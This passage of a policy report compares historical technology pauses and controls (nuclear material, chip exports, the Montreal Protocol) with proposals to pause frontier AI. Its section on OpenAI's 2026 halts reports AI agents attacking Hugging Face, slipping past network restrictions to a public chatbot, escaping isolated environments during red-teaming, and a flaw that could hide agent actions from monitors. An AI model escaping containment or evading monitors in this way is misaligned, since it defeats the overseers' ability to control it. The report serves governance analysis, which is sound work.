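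Governments could only partly copy this method for AI. The largest developers don't depend on research grants, but they do want government contracts, chips and permission to build data centres.

### The six months that no developer took

The Future of Life Institute organised the open letter of March 2023. Its signatories called for a public and verifiable six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The laboratories didn't agree to a pause, and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July. That same month, Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April that the company wasn't yet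 training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as agreement to the pause.

Berg's letter came from people who would have done the experiments themselves, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter didn't run the laboratories they wanted to stop. Those laboratories were also competing for a new market. The request was hard to apply, because a developer can't know for certain before training whether a model will be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter set no test for ending the pause other than the passage of time and a general hope for shared safety rules. The episode is good evidence that an appeal from outside doesn't stop commercial developers, but we can learn little from it about whether they would obey an order, since no government gave one.

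### OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026

Developers have since paused work for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company did after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have hacking abilities that the company's safety policy defines as "critical".

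For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller training runs and some work on Astra continued.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring. Automated systems now watch every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the problem seems serious, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes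 out as it works. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that this reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The halt did not visibly remove OpenAI from among the leading developers.

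The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions and used a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI had assumed this couldn't happen in its safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. This time OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all their use of tools. It decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by trying to break it. It also abandoned the model involved.

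OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that the agents escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had kept a few internet connections open for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before its release. The company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it worked to meet its own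 standards.

Unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, each of the two halts addressed a specific fault that one company could act on alone, and the September halt also had a stated condition for restarting. They are evidence that a commercial developer will stop for a week or two to repair its security, even while racing competitors. They are much weaker evidence that one would stop for six months, which could use up most of its lead.

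OpenAI also decided for itself when it had met the conditions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. The US government has a review process, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described it as voluntary and its details as unpublished.

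### Does progress rebound after a halt?

Some people, like Nora Belrose, oppose AI pauses partly because they expect a surge afterwards, when developers can suddenly use the better chips and ideas that have accumulated. This stored-up potential is usually called an overhang. The surge might be more dangerous than steady progress because everyone would have less time to get used to each new level of ability.

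Its size depends on how long the pause lasts and what it covers. Suppose the performance that a dollar of chips buys doubles every two years, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 2.7-fold a year, the rates given earlier in this report. A developer with an unchanged budget would then restart with the following increase in effective compute:

| Length of pause | Only chips improve | Chips and algorithms improve |
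|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 years | 5.7 times | About 800 times |

A six-month pause creates only a small overhang, but a five-year pause that let research on algorithms continue could create a very large one. Pausing that research too would avoid most of it. Even if models caught up completely afterwards, they would only reach the level they would have reached without a pause, and they would have been weaker in the meantime. The overhang objection is therefore about how fast models catch up, which a government could limit by requiring developers to scale up in steps.

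An AI Impacts researcher looked for past cases in which something external had stopped a technology while its main input kept improving, and in which progress then sped up. He went through several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production records and from 21 case studies of sudden progress, and found one partial example. The land speed record barely moved between 1939 and 1963, at first because of the Second World War. Jet engines improved in the meantime, and when drivers fitted them to cars, the record rose very quickly for two years. It didn't quite return to its old trend, and then it stalled again.

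The other possible examples were weaker. Optical cables had a pause and then a surge, but for technical reasons specific to cables. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in the price of alcohol. A related LessWrong discussion, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, considers naval buildups between the world wars and finds a similar pattern only in the United States, probably for different reasons.

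AI Impacts suggests three reasons rebounds are so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely; for example, stricter rules followed Asilomar. Investors and skilled staff leave a field that might face another ban. The input also improves more slowly once a major customer stops buying it. The first reason can also be an objection to pauses, since a temporary halt can become permanent. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors, and it eventually closed all its nuclear plants.

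It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. A reader of AI Impacts replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper even during a pause. Demand for chips would also fall less than AI Impacts assumed if a pause stopped only the training of new models, because companies would still need chips to run existing ones. The historical search is therefore good evidence against assuming that halts normally lead to a rebound, but AI looks more prone to one than most of the technologies the search covered.

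The search also missed a case that fits fairly well, perhaps because it concerns how often states tested weapons rather than how well the weapons performed. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, then the only countries with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them without a treaty or inspections. France, which was building its first bomb, took no part and tested it in 1960. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States followed with a long series of its own.

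The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 is the closest of the pauses discussed here to a worldwide halt among rival states. It lasted almost three years without any means of enforcement, and the Soviet Union evidently used part of that time to prepare to resume testing. But in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the three countries that had observed the moratorium, signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, and all three kept to it.

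## Controlling a scarce input: nuclear material and AI chips

The 1963 treaty limited how countries could test nuclear weapons but didn't ban building them. By then secrecy couldn't stop countries from building them either. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked a few recent physics PhDs to design a bomb without access to secret information, and they produced a credible design.

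A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large plants and specialised equipment. A government can therefore control the material without restricting the knowledge, provided that the material is essential, few can make it and inspectors can count it. People who want to pause AI hope that advanced chips meet the same conditions.

### Counting nuclear material

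Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. These members accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and in return get access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors check each site's books much as an auditor would:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

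The result should be close to zero. Inspectors compare the operator's figures with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Such a loss is hardest to detect at the biggest plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or enough for ten bombs.

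In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to sell sensitive equipment only under common conditions, including inspections.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. About seven did by the end of that decade, and nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, so his figure is a poor benchmark. A better measure is the dozens of countries that have the necessary industry but have never built a bomb.

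The controls have also failed several times. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, which gives inspectors access to undeclared sites in countries that accept it. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the plutonium figures were inconsistent. But other governments never found a response that worked, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Pakistan never joined the treaty. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

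A rival explanation is that alliances did the most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American nuclear weapons, so they had less need of their own, and the United States could threaten to withdraw its protection if they tried to build them. Alliances probably explain a lot, but their effect is hard to separate from that of controlling nuclear material. When South Korea pursued a bomb in the 1970s, the United States put pressure on its ally and also persuaded France to cancel the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium. Without control of the material, the pressure might not have had time to work.

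If alliances were the main reason nuclear weapons didn't spread further, the nuclear record is less encouraging for AI. A country wants a bomb mainly for protection, which an ally can provide. It also wants AI for its economy, and a promise of military help would not meet that need, though access to models hosted by an ally might partly meet it.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb after deciding to break its commitments. It equals the remaining work divided by the rate at which the country can do it.

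Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg, which meant it would have more enrichment to do to make a bomb. It also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, which slowed enrichment. US officials estimated that breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, rose from two or three months to at least a year. This was meant to give inspectors enough time to notice a violation and other governments enough time to react.

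The accounting worked, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but this didn't keep the parties in the deal. The United States left in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and by early 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to AI. It proposes limiting permitted models to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. That estimate could easily be wrong, but even a threefold error should leave about a year to react. Progress speeds up as models approach dangerous capabilities, because better models accelerate the research that leads to their successors. The essay therefore suggests destroying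 the weights of the strongest existing models, such as GPT-6, and, if someone publishes a model above the limit, reducing the number of chips anyone may hold.

Uranium resembles AI here more than the essay suggests. About two-thirds of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it is good enough for reactor fuel, which is why the 2015 deal limited Iran's stock of fuel-grade material so tightly. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how much training separates GPT-6 from a model that could, say, design a pandemic virus, whereas physicists can calculate how much enrichment work remains. Destroying weights would also achieve little while open-weight models remain available, because anyone could start from those models, which the essay estimates are six to eight months behind the leading ones.

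### Who makes the chips

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. The supply chain for AI chips has several. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only three firms make (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). TSMC prints the chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. ASML relies on a single German firm, Zeiss, for the machines' mirrors.

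ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, according to *AI breakout time*. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, the economist Barry Eichengreen and two colleagues write in Mint. By contrast, a country that wants parts for uranium centrifuges can usually find at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. Control over new AI chips could therefore be tighter than control over enrichment equipment has ever been.

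Existing chips are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The same chip can usually do both permitted and forbidden work, whereas reactor fuel needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, so an inspector who finds chips still has to establish what the owner is doing with them.

### What US export controls have achieved

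The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, as summarised in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, a statement from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office. It added further controls in December 2024 to make it harder for China to produce such chips itself, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

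In January 2026 the US government began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a fairly powerful chip, case by case, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned. China discourages its companies from buying American chips, to help its own producers. But Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that China made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026.

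A lot of banned hardware has still reached China. Researchers count different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts to about 1.5 million chips if all were recent models. That probably exceeds Epoch AI's upper estimate, since a recent chip counts as more than one H100.

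CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Ranges this wide show how little outsiders know about the smuggling. Trade records don't settle the amount either, because they conflict. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

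Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In late September 2026, they charged the owner of a Californian company with smuggling more than $300 million of AI hardware to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* cites a government count of 17 defendants in six investigations. Headline sums may overstate the alleged smuggling. In another case, prosecutors say an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but the shipments to China they describe came to about $510 million, according to Diario TI.

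Renting chips abroad was a bigger gap, and until recently it was legal. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the published weights of leading Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, that the developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. But Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the chips may have been abroad, in which case the developers might not have broken any law.

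Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. Exporters also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. It is too early to know how well these requirements work.

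Chinese substitutes remain scarce. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will provide as much computing power as 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, about 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million for the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, counting legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, was almost the same, but ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within a factor of ten.

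The controls seem to have limited China's compute far more than the quality of its best models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in AI compute at roughly 16 to one, yet Chinese models trail by only about six months. Distillation probably explains part of this, and a country can also concentrate its chips on a few models. So restricting a determined rival's chips probably won't make its models lag in proportion to the shortage.

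This record is weaker evidence of how an agreement that included China would work. China's government opposes the current controls, so it has little reason to help catch smugglers. The IAEA, by contrast, works mostly in countries that have agreed to its inspections. If China wanted a pause, its customs officers and police would be looking for undeclared chips too.

### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked how small a violation such an agreement could catch. They start from the principle that anyone with enough chips to break the agreement must be under control, and divide the task into three:

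- **Preventing escape** means making sure that monitored sites don't do forbidden training. Inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use and repeats of declared work all help, and as a last resort the authorities can cut the power.
- **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition** means following every new chip from the factory to a monitored site.
- **Detecting hidden capacity** means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

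For each task they look for an enforcement breaking point, the amount of compute below which a measure stops working. Preventing escape and preventing uncontrolled acquisition have no clear breaking point. Inspectors monitor each known chip individually, so the number of chips a violation would take matters little. A factory for advanced chips is also very hard to hide. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong essay, argues that factories are a better target than data centres for this reason.

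Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but that detection gets much worse below that size. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below it. Small sites are also far more numerous. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

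Sales records and company documents also help trace chips. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Whether this is good enough depends on how long a site of a given size would take to train a dangerous model. Training time is the total compute divided by the combined speed of the chips. An H100 in a training run does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10,000 of them do 4 × 10^18. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 is thought to have taken, needs 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 100 chips it needs about eight years. If the compute required for the same capability falls threefold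 each year, these times fall at the same rate.

| H100s | Now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 100 | 7.9 years | 11 months | 36 days |

A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, can already train a model using 10^25 FLOP within a year. After four years, 100 chips could train an equally capable model in just over a month. The authorities therefore can't enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP for long with satellites alone. They would have to know where nearly all the chips are.

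The frontier is a long way above this. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If dangerous training needs N chips today, and the requirement falls by a factor g each year, it stays above the 10,000 that satellites can find for

ln(N/10,000) / ln(g) years.

With N at 100,000 and g at 3, that is 2.1 years. With N at a million, it is 4.2 years. If the parties could slow progress in efficiency to a g of 1.5, the times would be 5.7 and 11.4 years. The calculation is rough, partly because Astra's chips are more powerful than H100s, which makes the true times somewhat longer. But it shows that slowing research on efficiency helps enforcement more than a tenfold increase in N, and that a ten-year pause can't depend on satellites alone.

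Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the limits of their analysis. The figure of 10,000 rests on one piece of public research, and intelligence agencies may do better. They leave aside legal, commercial and political obstacles, which could stop an agreement before technical ones do. They also don't work out how the United States and China would check each other, or what would happen after someone found a violation, the stage at which control of North Korea failed. And they count only specialised AI chips, so control would be harder if people could do dangerous training on gaming hardware.

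A comparison of eight published proposals found that they focus more on sites already under control than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Two of the eight contain no measure for finding hidden chips.

### Two plans for a long pause

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer one of the most detailed plans in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute believes that AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. The "hardwired pause" that researchers from Berkeley and elsewhere proposed in October 2026 relies more on chip design. Both plans assume that the United States and China want to stop but don't trust each other.

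| | Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10^22 | No production of chips that can train frontier models |
| Existing chips | Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents goes to a monitored site | Owners register them, inspectors monitor them, and inference-only chips gradually replace them |
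| Research | Bans on work that makes general AI more capable | Possible on training chips at internationally governed sites |
| Duration | Until it is safe to continue, potentially decades | About ten years, perhaps more |

The treaty's limits are strict enough that they would forbid training another model like DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download and which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

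The rule on 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would affect many universities and small companies. The 16-chip threshold is also more than 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. A small group that escaped notice would matter little at first, because 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But a site with 1,000 H100s would take 29 days. The treaty therefore depends on sales records, tax documents, informants and intelligence agencies to find larger sites that satellites could miss.

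The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that this one is unavoidable. If training keeps getting more efficient, ordinary computers could eventually train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers too. Single inventions can also make training suddenly more efficient, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, saved about as much compute as two years of normal progress. They think the ban could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and inspectors could interview them. This seems optimistic now that AI systems do a growing share of the research, since a ban would also have to cover what people ask their models to do.

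Critics also worry that a government could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think it is smaller than the risk of letting a handful of people control a superintelligent AI.

A country could also leave the treaty openly, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would still have its data centres and, judging by Astra, might train a new frontier model within half a year. Scher and colleagues concede that this breakout time may be too short. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen it to perhaps a decade or more, but their proposal keeps both so that people can keep using existing AI.

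The hardwired pause is meant to provide both benefits. Its chips would run AI models but be of little use for training them, much as reactor fuel can generate power but is not much good for weapons. This is possible because training requires operations that inference doesn't, and a chip can leave them out. Some designs also build an approved model's weights into the circuits. Such chips already exist but sell poorly, because the models in them soon go out of date. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, expect them to become more attractive once new frontier models stop appearing. After the old chips were gone, a country that left the pause would first have to make new chips capable of training, which takes far longer than a training run.

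That advantage would take a few years to arrive, because the world would still be full of chips that can train models, and inspectors would have to monitor them much as under the treaty. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates inference-only hardware as "medium" in readiness, meaning that it needs significant work before anyone can use it in practice. Eichengreen and his colleagues add in the Mint article that the parties would need a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories, and that the companies whose models were already approved could become protected monopolies.

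If users discover a dangerous fault in a model whose weights are fixed in a chip, the developer also can't correct it without replacing the hardware. This loses much of the safety advantage of a hosted model. More flexible chips avoid this problem but are less secure against misuse.

The plan also assumes that running existing models is safe enough. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe or do much of AI research by itself, controlling training is no longer enough. Inference-only chips could still run thousands of agents looking for more efficient training methods, and each discovery would make the remaining training chips more dangerous. This objection is stronger now than when they wrote, so a hardwired pause would probably need some restriction on research too.

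AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes starting with inspectors instead of chips. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read messages, code and records of compute use. They could check compliance with detailed rules that counting chips could not verify, such as a ban on AI doing research unsupervised. But they could inspect only companies they knew about, so someone would still have to look for the others.

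### The case against the nuclear model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that plans of this kind rest on a false comparison. It gives three reasons:

- AI is useful in almost every industry, while the most important use of nuclear technology, politically, is in weapons.
- AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, China may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
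- Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

The essay argues that it is better to strengthen the bodies that already oversee fields such as aviation, medicines and banking, and that time spent on an "IAEA for AI" is wasted.

AI's many uses are a strong argument against rationing AI in general, but a weaker one against stopping the next frontier model, since both plans would let people keep using current models. AI's value increases gradually, which may make an agreement easier, because a small violation would gain the cheater little, whereas a single hidden nuclear bomb could be decisive. This would not be true if some level of AI gave its owner a decisive advantage, a possibility the essay mentions but considers unproven.

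The disagreement about chips is mostly about time. The essay accepts that export controls give a country a temporary lead over its competitors, but denies that they can stop a technology from spreading for good. Defenders of the two plans could agree with that. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the supply chain to remain concentrated for some years, and the figures on Huawei's output support them. Chips are much harder to contain than uranium, so the nuclear model is the wrong one if the aim is to prevent the spread of AI permanently. Chip controls do look usable for a delay of several years, at least while a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of chips to train.

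## Withdrawing what is already in use: ozone-depleting chemicals, leaded petrol and smallpox

Chip controls do almost nothing about the models people already have. But governments have got rid of a few harmful things after they had spread almost everywhere. The best-known examples are the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, leaded petrol and smallpox. The American ban on alcohol is the best-known failure, though it may have reduced drinking more than people generally assume.

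### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that don't burn. Companies once used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There they release chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but international talks achieved little until May 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months later.

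The treaty at first required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. As the evidence of damage grew and substitutes improved, members brought the dates forward. Rich countries had to end almost all production and consumption of them by the end of 1995, and developing countries by 2010. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that when members agreed to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covered, the change bound all of them six months later, without new ratification. By 2011 members had cut their combined consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 98%, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Success in the making* (2012).

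Industry had predicted a much worse outcome. In 1987 American companies were selling more than $500 million of CFCs a year, equipment worth over $128 billion relied on them, and the industries concerned argued that no acceptable alternative existed. But Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. In 1989 the chemical company DuPont expected methods that needed no fluorocarbons to replace about a third of CFC use by 2000, and four years later it expected them to replace about half. Few substitutes were available in volume when governments signed the treaty, so it probably created much of the demand for them.

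The producers were also few enough to negotiate with. DuPont alone made 20 to 25% of the world's CFCs, according to the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News (*DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, 1986). The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* reported that eight producers from around the world shared the toxicity testing of one substitute. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's support for international limits owed a lot to self-interest, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and regulation was likely to improve the market for their replacements. The treaty still worked, so if a leading AI company would profit from a proposed rule, that is a reason to read the rule carefully but only weak evidence that it would fail.

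Members still had to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. From 1990 they couldn't import the main CFCs from non-members, and by 1993 they couldn't export CFCs to non-members or buy refrigerators containing CFCs from them. The treaty also raised the possibility of a ban on importing goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. Experts concluded in 1993 that detecting traces of CFCs on these goods would cost far more than it was worth, but by then the threat of a ban had probably had some effect. South Korea, which joined in 1992, could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, but it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989 and risked losing its main markets if it stayed outside the treaty.

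India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's population, said they would join only if they received enough money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million for India and China, and received another $510 million for 1994–96.

A simple inequality shows how the trade limits and the money worked together. Suppose switching to substitutes costs a country c, the fund pays F of that, and the country would lose profits of X if every export market closed to the affected goods. If members make up a share m of those markets, joining pays when

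c − F < mX.

If c is $300 million and X is $500 million, a country without aid gains by joining once members make up more than 60% of its markets. With $100 million of aid, the threshold falls to 40%. Each country that joins raises m, the members' share, for the others, so the fund mattered most at the beginning, when m was low. The OECD describes the same effect without a formula, but says nobody can tell how much each incentive contributed.

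### CFC-11 after the ban

The treaty's members have also had to deal with cheating. *International regulation of ozone and climate under the Montreal Protocol*, by EIA, a campaign group that investigated smuggling, says that illegal trade made up 20% of the global CFC trade by the late 1990s. Members responded by requiring licences for imports and exports.

A later and more serious violation involved CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam. The Protocol has banned its production since 2010. Old foam still leaks it, so emissions should have fallen slowly. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions in 2014–16 were instead about 25% above their 2002–12 average. Further measurements traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

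China announced stricter inspections, and the emissions soon fell. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes a year, 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014–17.

Scientists found the violation by sampling air, without entering a Chinese factory, but it had been going on for about five years when they announced it. Montzka's team estimates that 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes of unreported CFC-11 went into new products, from which it can still leak. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) nevertheless think the world has avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. Taking five years to detect the violation was tolerable because the damage depends on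 the total amount released, and a few hidden factories add little to that total.

The remaining problems come partly from what the treaty left out. It exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators expected this use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) cites a study that found this use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs don't harm ozone but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. Future violations may also become harder to detect. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the recovery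 is disappearing.

### Leaded petrol

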